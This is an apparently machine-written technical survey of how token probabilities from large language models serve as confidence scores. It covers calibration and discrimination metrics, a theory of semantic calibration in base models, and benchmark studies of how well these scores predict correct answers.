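# A language model's generation confidence as an estimate of whether it can solve a problem

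## How confidence is computed and what it is meant to estimate

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. Researchers and developers often treat these probabilities as a running estimate of whether the model can solve the problem. They assume that if the model gave high probability to everything it wrote, its answer is probably right. They use this estimate partly because the probabilities already exist by the time the answer does, while repeated attempts take extra computation and a human check takes someone's time.

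Generation confidence means any score computed from the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens it writes. Many such scores exist, and they can disagree. People also use them to estimate different things, and a score that estimates one of them well can be a poor estimate of another.

### From raw scores to a confidence number

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the arithmetic of a single step. Every model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The network converts the context (the prompt plus everything the model has written so far) into a vector of numbers for each position. It multiplies the vector at the last position by a learned matrix that has one row per vocabulary token. The result is a raw score, or logit, for each candidate token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

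$$p_i=\frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_m e^{l_m/T}}$$

Here $l_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the model's operator chooses. At $T=1$ the logits are unchanged. As $T$ approaches 0, nearly all the probability moves to the top token, and a very high $T$ makes all tokens about equally likely. A decoder then draws a token at random from this distribution, sometimes after discarding unlikely candidates. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. The decoder adds the chosen token to the context, and the model computes a distribution for the next token.

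The probabilities a user sees often differ from those used to sample the tokens. Common inference software, including vLLM and the OpenAI API, typically returns log-probabilities computed at $T=1$, whatever temperature the decoder used, according to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025).

Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the sequence probability, which at $T=1$ is the chance that the model would write exactly this response to this prompt. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ tokens,

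$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t,\qquad p_t=P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99. Their product is 0.677. Each further token multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1, so long responses end up with tiny values. A thousand tokens at 0.99 each give a sequence probability near 0.00004, although the model was close to certain at every step. The usual remedy is to take the $n$-th root. This gives the length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

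$$\tilde P(y\mid x)=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t\Big)^{1/n}=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\Big)$$

The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.907 for the four-token answer and 0.99 for the thousand-token response. Some papers instead report the average log-probability, or perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean. All three measures put responses in the same order of confidence.

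Sequence probability and its length-normalised form use only the tokens the model wrote. Token entropy takes in the alternatives as well:

$$H_t=-\sum_i p_{t,i}\log p_{t,i}$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, so high entropy means low confidence. It can change even if the probability of the chosen token stays the same. If the chosen token has probability 0.5 and a single competitor has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If fifty competitors have 0.01 each instead, it is 2.65. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, also use two simpler measures, the probability of the top token and the difference in probability between the top two.

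Scoring a whole response requires choosing which tokens to count and how to combine their probabilities (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*). The score can cover the full response, including the reasoning trace (the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer), or only the final answer. The probabilities can be combined with a geometric or an arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is more sensitive to a single improbable token, but in a long text neither changes much. If every token in a thousand-token response has a probability of 0.99 and one drops to 0.01, the geometric mean falls from 0.990 to 0.985 and the arithmetic mean from 0.990 to 0.989. One bad step in a long derivation can therefore have almost no effect on the score. To address this, some methods weight tokens by relevance, as *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) describes,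 and others score short windows of text.

None of these numbers is by itself the probability that a response is correct. Sequence probability is the probability of one exact string, but a correct solution can be written in many ways. A model that always solves a problem but words the solution differently each time will give each response a tiny probability. Length normalisation removes the penalty for length, but *MARS* (2024) points out that the result [does not correspond to an actual probability distribution]().

 

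Probabilities on the answer tokens alone can mislead for a different reason. The model computes them given the reasoning it has already written, so a wrong result can be very probable once the reasoning contains a slip. A model that has written "17 × 6 = 112" will copy 112 into its final answer with near certainty. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) therefore uses the length-normalised score only as an input to a function, fitted on validation runs, that converts it into a probability of success. Fitting a map from raw confidence to observed accuracy on problems with known answers is called recalibration.

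### Three targets

A confidence score may be meant to estimate whether a given answer is right, how often the model solves the problem, or how hard the problem is for solvers in general.

A confidence score can estimate the solve rate, which is the share of repeated attempts at a problem that a given model gets right under fixed settings, or the correctness of a particular answer. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that the right target depends on what the model has already written. Before any reasoning, only the prompt $x$ exists, and the target is the solve rate, $P(c=1\mid x)$, where $c=1$ means a correct answer. Once there is a reasoning trace $z$ and an answer $\hat y$, the target becomes $P(c=1\mid x,z,\hat y)$, the probability that this answer is correct. If a model solves a problem seven times in ten, a perfect estimate of its solve rate is 0.7 on every attempt,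 while a perfect judge of the answers would give 1 to the seven correct attempts and 0 to the other three.

Sequence probability and solve rate have an exact connection. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, define the solve rate as the expected share of correct answers under a given way of sampling. That amounts to adding up the probabilities of all the responses that end in the right answer $a^*$:

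$$s(x)=\sum_{y:\,\mathrm{ans}(y)=a^*}P(y\mid x)$$

with $P$ taken under the sampling settings in use. Nobody can list all those responses, so researchers run the model $K$ times and count the successes. With small $K$ the count is noisy. Lugoloobi and colleagues made 5 attempts per problem with their largest model and 50 with smaller ones. For a problem with a true solve rate of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.22 with 5 attempts and 0.07 with 50. Noise of that size can make a good predictor of solve rate look worse than it is.

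Measuring how hard a problem is for solvers in general requires a population of solvers. Bao and colleagues use eight language models and define difficulty as the share that get the problem wrong. On two sets of competition mathematics, this measure had rank correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 with difficulty labels derived from human data, so even general difficulty depends on which solvers are counted. One of their problems shows how much the possible targets of a confidence estimate can differ. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved it in its original wording, while three quarters of the reference models failed. Given seven other forms of the problem with the same mathematical content, Qwen3-8B answered correctly twice and incorrectly three times, and twice it produced no answer that the software could extract. Rewordings are not repeated attempts at the same prompt, but the result suggests that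 one correct answer was weak evidence of a reliable ability.

Solve rate also depends on the sampling temperature. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and three benchmarks. At zero temperature the model always picks its top token, so the solve rate is either 0 or 1 unless something else introduces randomness. As the temperature rose, the solve rate on almost every problem either fell from 1 or climbed from 0 to a peak and then fell. The log-probabilities that most software reports for a given text are the same at every temperature, so they don't directly reflect this change.

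A model's solve rate also depends on its reasoning effort, tools and token limit. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high, its majority-vote accuracy over five attempts on mathematics benchmarks rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions across many disciplines, according to figures compiled by R&D World (2026). In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, and that about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. A model that fails under a tight limit may therefore have just run out of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and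 colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that scores also change when models can submit repeatedly and are told whether a submission was correct.

The two main alternatives to generation confidence, answer agreement and stated confidence, do not require access to token probabilities. Answer agreement is how often separately sampled responses reach the same final answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compute it as the share of $K$ responses that match the most common answer. This share equals the observed solve rate only when the most common answer is correct, and computing it requires $K$ full reasoning traces. Stated confidence is a level the model writes in words or numbers when asked. It takes little computation but is coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language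 Models* (2026) reports that stated values are frequently multiples of 5%, while fewer than 1% of token probabilities are. Token probabilities also tended to be higher than the stated values. A hybrid method asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence, which requires some further computation.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To test this, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin. A calibrated score lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one lies below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by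 the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Ma and colleagues measured confidence as the arithmetic mean of token probabilities over full responses from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model got 82% right and the ECE was only 0.053. On the harder GSMHard, accuracy dropped to 35% and the ECE rose to 0.457. These figures suggest that average confidence stayed around 0.8 while accuracy fell. If so, the low ECE on GSM8K was partly luck, because the model's usual confidence happened to be close to its accuracy on that set.

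Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, of one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties usually counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

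A confidence score can discriminate well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and its confidence is 0.99 on those 60 and 0.97 on the other 40. Every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, so AUROC is 1, but mean confidence is 0.982, which exceeds accuracy by 0.38. If confidence were instead 0.60 on every problem, calibration would be perfect, but the score would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and Finlay and colleagues both warn of this case. The table also includes the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better.

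| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE (one bin from 0.9 to 1, or one at 0.60) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on solved problems, 0.97 on unsolved | 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.60 on every problem | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |

ECE and the Brier score both favour the constant confidence over the overconfident one, even though a constant can't distinguish correct answers from errors. Recalibration can completely repair the overconfident scores by mapping 0.99 to 1 and 0.97 to 0, but no mapping can repair the constant. AUROC is therefore the better test of whether raw token probabilities hold information about correctness. ECE measures how closely the stated confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers.

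When a test mixes many problems, a high AUROC can come entirely from telling easy problems from hard ones, with no ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one on the same problem. For example, if a model solves one problem in 9 of 10 attempts and another in 1 of 10, and the score for each attempt equals the problem's solve rate, AUROC is 0.90 across the twenty attempts. Within either problem it is 0.5, because all ten attempts have the same score.

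### Decisions that need an estimate

An estimate of success can guide the choice to answer, abstain, sample more, stop early or pass the problem to a stronger model. These choices are made at different times, and generation confidence is available for only some of them.

Before generation, there are no output-token probabilities to score. Deciding whether to send a problem to a stronger model without trying it first, or how many attempts to allow, therefore requires estimating the solve rate from the prompt alone. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimate it with probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input.

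During generation, a score over the text so far can help decide whether to stop early. That decision depends on whether the current attempt is likely to succeed and whether more tokens would help. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a rule that stops reasoning based on uncertainty words in the trace, with a threshold fitted to each model on well-posed problems. A rule based on token probabilities could work the same way.

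After a model generates an answer, the choice between giving it and abstaining depends on whether that particular answer is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the confidence threshold for answering depends on the penalties for error and abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 0.8. Applying that rule directly requires calibrated confidence, but a firm that has people check the least certain tenth of its answers only needs confidence scores that rank answers well by how likely they are to be right.

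Whether sampling more helps depends on the solve rate $s$. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-s)^K$. Ten attempts give a 65% chance when $s$ is 0.1 and a 1% chance when $s$ is 0.001, and a success is useful only if something can distinguish it from the failures. A system can also wait until the cheaper model has finished before deciding whether to pass the problem on. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes systems that forward a query when the low-cost route is not trustworthy enough. This decision also depends on how difficult the problem is for other solvers, since forwarding it to a stronger model that would also fail only adds cost.

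## Theory of when an answer's probability should match its chance of being right

All the decisions described above depend on an estimate of success, but a base model is trained only to predict text. Training pushes the model to give high probability to whatever people were likely to write next. Being correct raises a string's probability only to the extent that people tend to write correct things, and other features of the string also affect its probability. If an answer's probability does match its chance of being right, the match therefore needs an explanation.

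### What else a string's probability reflects

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.3, "The capital is Paris" with 0.2 and "Rome" with 0.1. The most likely string has a probability of 0.4, but the most likely meaning has 0.9, because the first three strings give the same answer. Someone who used the string's probability as the chance of being right would conclude that the model will probably fail, although nine in ten of its responses are correct. Length normalisation doesn't fix this. If "The capital is Paris" has four tokens, its length-normalised probability is 0.67, while the one-token answer "Paris" stays at 0.4, even though they mean the same thing.

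Splitting probability across wordings can also make a wrong answer the most likely string. If the three Paris strings had probabilities of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15, and "Rome" had 0.4, "Rome" would be the most likely string even though Paris had a total of 0.6. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests, where a valid answer that is missing from the options, such as "PC", takes probability from a listed one, such as "computer". The paper's remedy is to reweight each option by how likely it is in that kind of task generally.

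*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a measure of the loss. For a set of options $\mathcal L$, where $G_\ell$ is the set of all strings that mean the same as option $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{SFC}(\mathcal L,x)=\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal L}\big(P(G_\ell\mid x)-P(\ell\mid x)\big)$$

Probability lost to unlisted strings cannot change which option the model prefers if it totals less than the difference between the top two options. The first example, with "Paris" and "Rome" as the options, does not meet this condition, since the unlisted strings have a total probability of 0.5 and the difference is 0.3. The model still prefers the right option because all of that 0.5 belongs to Paris. Even when the condition is met, the probability of the chosen string can still be far below the probability of its meaning.

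Some requests have several acceptable answers with different meanings. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model ten requests for a random choice, such as flipping a coin or drawing a bingo ball, and sampled five replies to each. Every reply was valid. For the bingo ball, GPT-4.1's chosen tokens had an average probability of 0.09, which fell to 0.04 when the prompt asked for a uniformly random draw. For the coin, the probability was 1.0, and both models always answered "heads". With 75 equally good bingo balls, a model that followed the request perfectly would give each one a probability of only 0.013, so low confidence here doesn't indicate failure. Grouping different wordings of the same answer wouldn't help, because each ball is a different answer. A score would have to add up the probabilities of all valid replies. The same problem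 arises in problem solving, where a request for any prime number above 100 has infinitely many right answers and a proof can often begin in several equally good ways.

A right answer can also have a low probability because it is unusual text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed that this affects accuracy, using rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Each message has exactly one correct decoding, so how ordinary the decoded sentence is should not matter. They took 100 sentences from a news site, made them less likely by swapping in improbable words, and then less likely still by shuffling the words. GPT-4's accuracy was 0.51 when the right output was an ordinary sentence and 0.13 when it was a shuffled one.

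Their explanation uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

If a model had mastered the cipher, the first factor would be zero for every decoding but one, so the second factor would not matter. When a model has only partly mastered it, several decodings remain possible, and $P(\text{output})$ favours the most ordinary one. GPT-4's errors fit this account. For example, it wrote "own" where the correct decoding ended in "a bridge of their owl". The model ran at temperature 0, so it must have given "own" a higher probability than "owl".

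The cipher results are dated, but a later reasoning model showed a weaker form of the same pattern. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, which writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely outputs to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to use more tokens on the unlikely ones. These experiments measured accuracy, and the likelihood of the sentences came from a separate model, GPT-2. They therefore show that plausibility can lead a model to a wrong answer, but not how much it distorts a confidence score.

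### Calibration as a by-product of prediction

Base models are often well calibrated when the whole answer is a single token. On multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to write A, B, C or D, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs) and less so afterwards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) reprints this result and gives a simple argument for why learning to predict text should make a model calibrated.

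Base training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log \hat p(y)$ over the training text, where $\hat p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to a string $y$. Let $A$ be the set of strings to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose these strings have a total probability of 0.7 under the model but make up only 0.6 of the training text. Now multiply the probability of every string in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At $s=1$ the loss changes at the rate

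$$\frac{dL}{ds}\Big|_{s=1}=\hat p(A)-p(A)$$

where $p$ is the distribution of the training text. In the example the rate is 0.1, so making $s$ slightly smaller than 1 would reduce the loss. If the model could have learned such a simple adjustment, training should already have made it. At the end of successful training the two totals should therefore nearly match.

Kalai and colleagues compare this to testing a weather forecaster. A weak test checks whether, on days when the forecast chance of rain exceeds some threshold, it rains as often as the forecasts imply. A strict test checks calibration at every forecast level. Their argument covers a single threshold, so it supports only the weak test, and a low ECE requires more than that.

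The argument also concerns whether the model's probabilities match text, which can be false. A model that gave every string the same probability would pass the test without any knowledge of the language. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model must make mistakes on arbitrary facts that it had no way to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Ideally, such a model would spread its probability over many dates, so that each guess had low confidence.

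Good calibration on single tokens may not carry over to long responses. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's token entropy on its own text with its loss on human text. The two should be equal if the model is as uncertain as it should be. Work from 2020 found that they match at the start of a generation, but that entropy rises as the text gets longer. The 2025 paper attributes this rise mainly to errors that accumulate as the model builds on its own output.

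### From strings to meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument from strings to the meanings of whole answers. They start with a function $B$ that sorts every possible response to a prompt into groups. In principle the grouping can be anything, but the useful case puts all wordings of one answer together. The probability of an answer $a$ is then the sum over its wordings:

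$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_{y:\,B(x,y)=a}P(y\mid x)$$

The semantic confidence $q(x)$ is the probability of the most likely answer, which is 0.9 in the Paris example. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, among the questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, the most likely answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Answer agreement estimates semantic confidence from samples and approaches it as the number of samples grows.

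Semantic confidence can differ from the solve rate, even in a perfectly calibrated model. Among questions with a confidence of 0.7, the likeliest answer is right on 70%, and the solve rate on those is 0.7. On the other 30%, the likeliest answer is wrong, so the right answer has a probability of at most 0.3. The average solve rate is therefore between 0.49 and 0.58, which means a single attempt would succeed less often than the model's most common answer would be right.

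The argument for expecting semantic calibration has three steps. First, a model that can predict which answers it is likely to give can easily learn to correct its confidence in them. Second, training makes every correction that is easy to learn. Third, a model with no such corrections left is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only the third step, so the explanation starts there.

Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on a group of questions but gets 60% of them right. Multiplying the probability of every wording of its most likely answer by 6/7, and the probability of everything else by 4/3, would lower its confidence to 60%. The loss would rise by $\ln(7/6)=0.154$ on the 60% of questions where the most likely answer is right, and fall by $\ln(4/3)=0.288$ on the other 40%. The average loss would fall by about 0.023 per question, so the miscalibrated model's loss was not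 at its minimum.

The general form of this correction multiplies the probability of every response in the likeliest group by $e^{\tau(q)}$ and then rescales. The function $\tau$ sets the size and direction of the correction at each confidence level. A model is locally loss-optimal if no correction of this kind lowers its expected loss. For a small correction of size $\varepsilon$, the loss changes at the rate

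$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=\mathbb E\big[\tau(q)\,(q-r)\big]$$

where $r$ is 1 if the likeliest answer is right and 0 otherwise. This rate is zero for every possible $\tau$ only if average accuracy equals confidence at every level, which is the definition of semantic calibration. Because the loss is convex in these corrections, larger ones cannot help either. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that semantic calibration and this form of local loss optimality are equivalent, whatever the grouping. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when such corrections could gain it little.

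The middle link, that training leaves no easy correction unused, is an assumption. It is fairly modest, since it requires only that no simple change would improve the model, which need not be the best possible predictor. An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues partly supports it. They showed that if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks yields a model that those corrections can't improve. Real language models may not meet the theorem's conditions.

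The remaining link concerns what makes a correction easy. The correction applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time, so it must adjust its very first token according to where the response is likely to end up. Nakkiran and colleagues show that each candidate token's probability must be multiplied by

$$1+\big(e^{\tau(q)}-1\big)\,g$$

and then rescaled. Here $g$ is the probability that the response will end in the likeliest answer if the model writes that token next. Reducing confidence from 70% to 60% requires $e^{\tau}=0.64$. If the likeliest answer is Paris, the opening token "Paris" has $g=1$ and its probability is multiplied by 0.64, while "Rome" has $g=0$ and keeps its weight. The token "The" could lead to either city. If it leads to Paris nine times in ten, the multiplier is 0.68.

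A model therefore has to be able to compute $g$ to make the correction accurately, and the correction is simple once it can. This is why a base model must be able to predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing, meaning which answers it tends to give and how often. It doesn't have to identify the right one. The theorem shows that a small addition to the network could represent the correction once $g$ is available, but not that training would find that addition, so this link too remains partly conjectural.

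### Testing the predictions

The theory predicts that base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. It also predicts that reinforcement learning and similar methods can break calibration, because they replace the cross-entropy loss on which the argument depends. A reasoning trace can break it too, because a model that hasn't yet worked through a hard problem often can't predict the answer it will reach. The last two predictions are weaker than the first, because such training and reasoning only remove the reason to expect calibration. A well-calibrated reasoning model therefore wouldn't refute the theory, but a badly calibrated base model answering familiar questions directly would count against it.

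Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and Microsoft's phi-4, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared base models with post-trained ones, which developers have trained further to follow instructions or reason. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, reasoning followed by an answer.

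For each question, they drew 50 responses at temperature 1. Text-matching rules extracted the final answer from most of the mathematical responses. For the rest, Qwen3-14B reduced each response to its core answer, and on the non-mathematical questions it also judged which answers meant the same thing. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE. The table gives their results for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2.

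| Model | Base, short answer | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Post-trained, short answer | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The first prediction held up well. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated on all four datasets, whether they gave a short answer or a full sentence. The sentence format matters because the worked examples deliberately varied the phrasing, which spread each answer's probability over many strings. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

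Many post-trained models were badly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. However, difficulties with the format may account for part of the most extreme errors in the table. An overconfident model can't have a calibration error above 1 minus its accuracy, so an error of 0.95 means that at most about 5% of the answers were right, which is very low even for competition problems answered without reasoning. Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning although the prompt asked for a short answer, and the researchers discarded responses that ran too long.

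A comparison of three related models better isolates the effect of the training method. The models were Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on example responses with the cross-entropy loss, and a version that then went through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones. The base model and the fine-tuned version were better calibrated than the preference-trained one, as expected from the theory. However, the comparison covers only models derived from one base model and does not test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, whose measured effect is discussed with the training experiments.

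Base models that reasoned were underconfident on mathematics. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but semantic confidence is only 0.6. If most problems look like this, accuracy is close to 100% and confidence is far below it. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Reasoning therefore does not always shift confidence in the same direction, and a single correction fitted on easy problems could make the estimates worse on hard ones.

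The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism directly. They added a small trainable component to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the component predicted this distribution accurately and poorly calibrated where it did not. This fits the theory, but the test covered only 15 combinations of model and response style, all from one model family and one dataset. Most of the badly predicted cases involved reasoning, so some other effect of reasoning on calibration could explain much of the correlation. The smallest model's full-sentence answers were a useful exception, because they involved no reasoning but were still hard to predict and poorly calibrated.

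Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies had already reported versions of all three patterns. Their experiments confirm the patterns on a much wider range of models, but don't test whether the theory can predict a wholly unknown pattern.

Commercial models can have a large gap between confidence and accuracy after post-training. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers per question from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and models from Google, xAI and Mistral, and grouped the answers by meaning. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.17 to 0.67 across three sets of questions. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of 0.835 and an accuracy of 0.482. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.4 got 10% right and had an ECE of 0.45. An error that large at such low accuracy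 must come from overconfidence. Repeated samples from these models often agreed on a wrong answer.

### Where the guarantee stops

Even where the theory applies, one response is usually not enough to measure semantic confidence. A user who sees only "It's Paris", with a sequence probability of 0.3, can't tell how much probability the model assigns to other wordings of the same answer. One response is enough when the answer has only one possible wording, such as a multiple-choice letter, because the string and its meaning then have the same probability. The theory gives no comparable support to length-normalised probability or token entropy over a long response, so how well those scores work has to be tested on benchmarks.

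Reasoning makes the difference between one response and many even larger. The probability of an answer $a$ is an average over all the reasoning traces $z$ the model might write:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,z)$$

A single response gives only one trace and its $P(a\mid x,z)$. Suppose half of a model's traces lead to the answer 12 and half to 15, and after each trace the model assigns 99% probability to the answer that trace reached. The semantic confidence in either answer is then about 50%, much lower than the confidence measured from any single response.

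The usual estimate of semantic confidence picks the most common answer in a set of samples and reports its share of those same samples. Wang and colleagues prove that this estimate is too high on average, because it favours answers that happened to come up more often than their true probability. If two answers each have a true probability of 0.5, the leading answer's expected share is 0.62 with 10 samples and 0.56 with 50. Choosing the answer on one half of the samples and measuring its share on the other half corrects for this. In their tests, the correction lowered ECE for all 15 pairs of model and question set, but mostly by less than 0.02, so the commercial models' overconfidence was mainly real.

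Calibration is also a property of a set of questions, so it does not identify which answers are wrong. The model may give the same wrong answer to a question every time, with a confidence of 1. Averaging can also hide differences between types of question. If a model has 70% confidence on both algebra and geometry, but gets 90% of the algebra and 50% of the geometry right, it is perfectly calibrated on an equal mixture of the two and badly calibrated on each. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model should be calibrated on each type separately if it can also recognise the type. It can probably tell apart datasets as different as trivia and school mathematics. It is less clear whether it can make finer distinctions, such as telling a standard problem from a version with a subtle trap.

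The theory covers only questions drawn from the distribution on which the model was trained. Nakkiran and colleagues suppose that pretraining data are broad enough for models to behave as if they had trained on ordinary test sets. They expect exceptions, such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model that has learned how often people repeat a falsehood can give it a high probability, which reflects how common the claim is in the text rather than whether it is true. Kalai and colleagues likewise list errors in training data and unfamiliar prompts among the causes of false answers. A model may therefore give a confident answer to a problem unlike any in its training text, with no theoretical reason to trust that confidence.

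## Benchmark studies across different problems

The theory gives a reason to expect base models to be calibrated when they answer directly, but it doesn't cover scores computed from a single long response. Benchmark studies test those scores by running a model on many problems with known answers and checking whether its confidence is higher on the ones it gets right. It usually is, but how useful the difference is depends on the model, the tokens included in the score and, above all, which responses the researchers compare.

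### From multiple-choice letters to chat models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four base models from Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They listed the options of multiple-choice questions by letter, so that each answer was a single token. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But replacing one option with "none of the above" reduced accuracy and calibration. A version trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated, but changing the temperature made it fairly well calibrated on several tests.

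For questions without listed options, the model wrote an answer and then judged whether it was true, with the probability of "True" as the score. This was harder than judging listed options because models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. The score still separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and code, and larger models did better. Showing the model several of its other attempts before it judged an answer also helped.

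Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict their solve rate from the question alone. After training on trivia, a model could partly predict which mathematics and code problems it would solve, although its estimates for those problems were poorly calibrated. Because the model might have learned only how hard questions are in general, the researchers compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, so at least part of what the models had learned was specific to their own abilities.

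Most people use chat models, which have had further training. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 of them on five multiple-choice datasets, with almost 600,000 prompts. The models answered without reasoning, and the study measured their confidence as the probability of the chosen letter. Most models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were not significantly better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21 across the 14 models).

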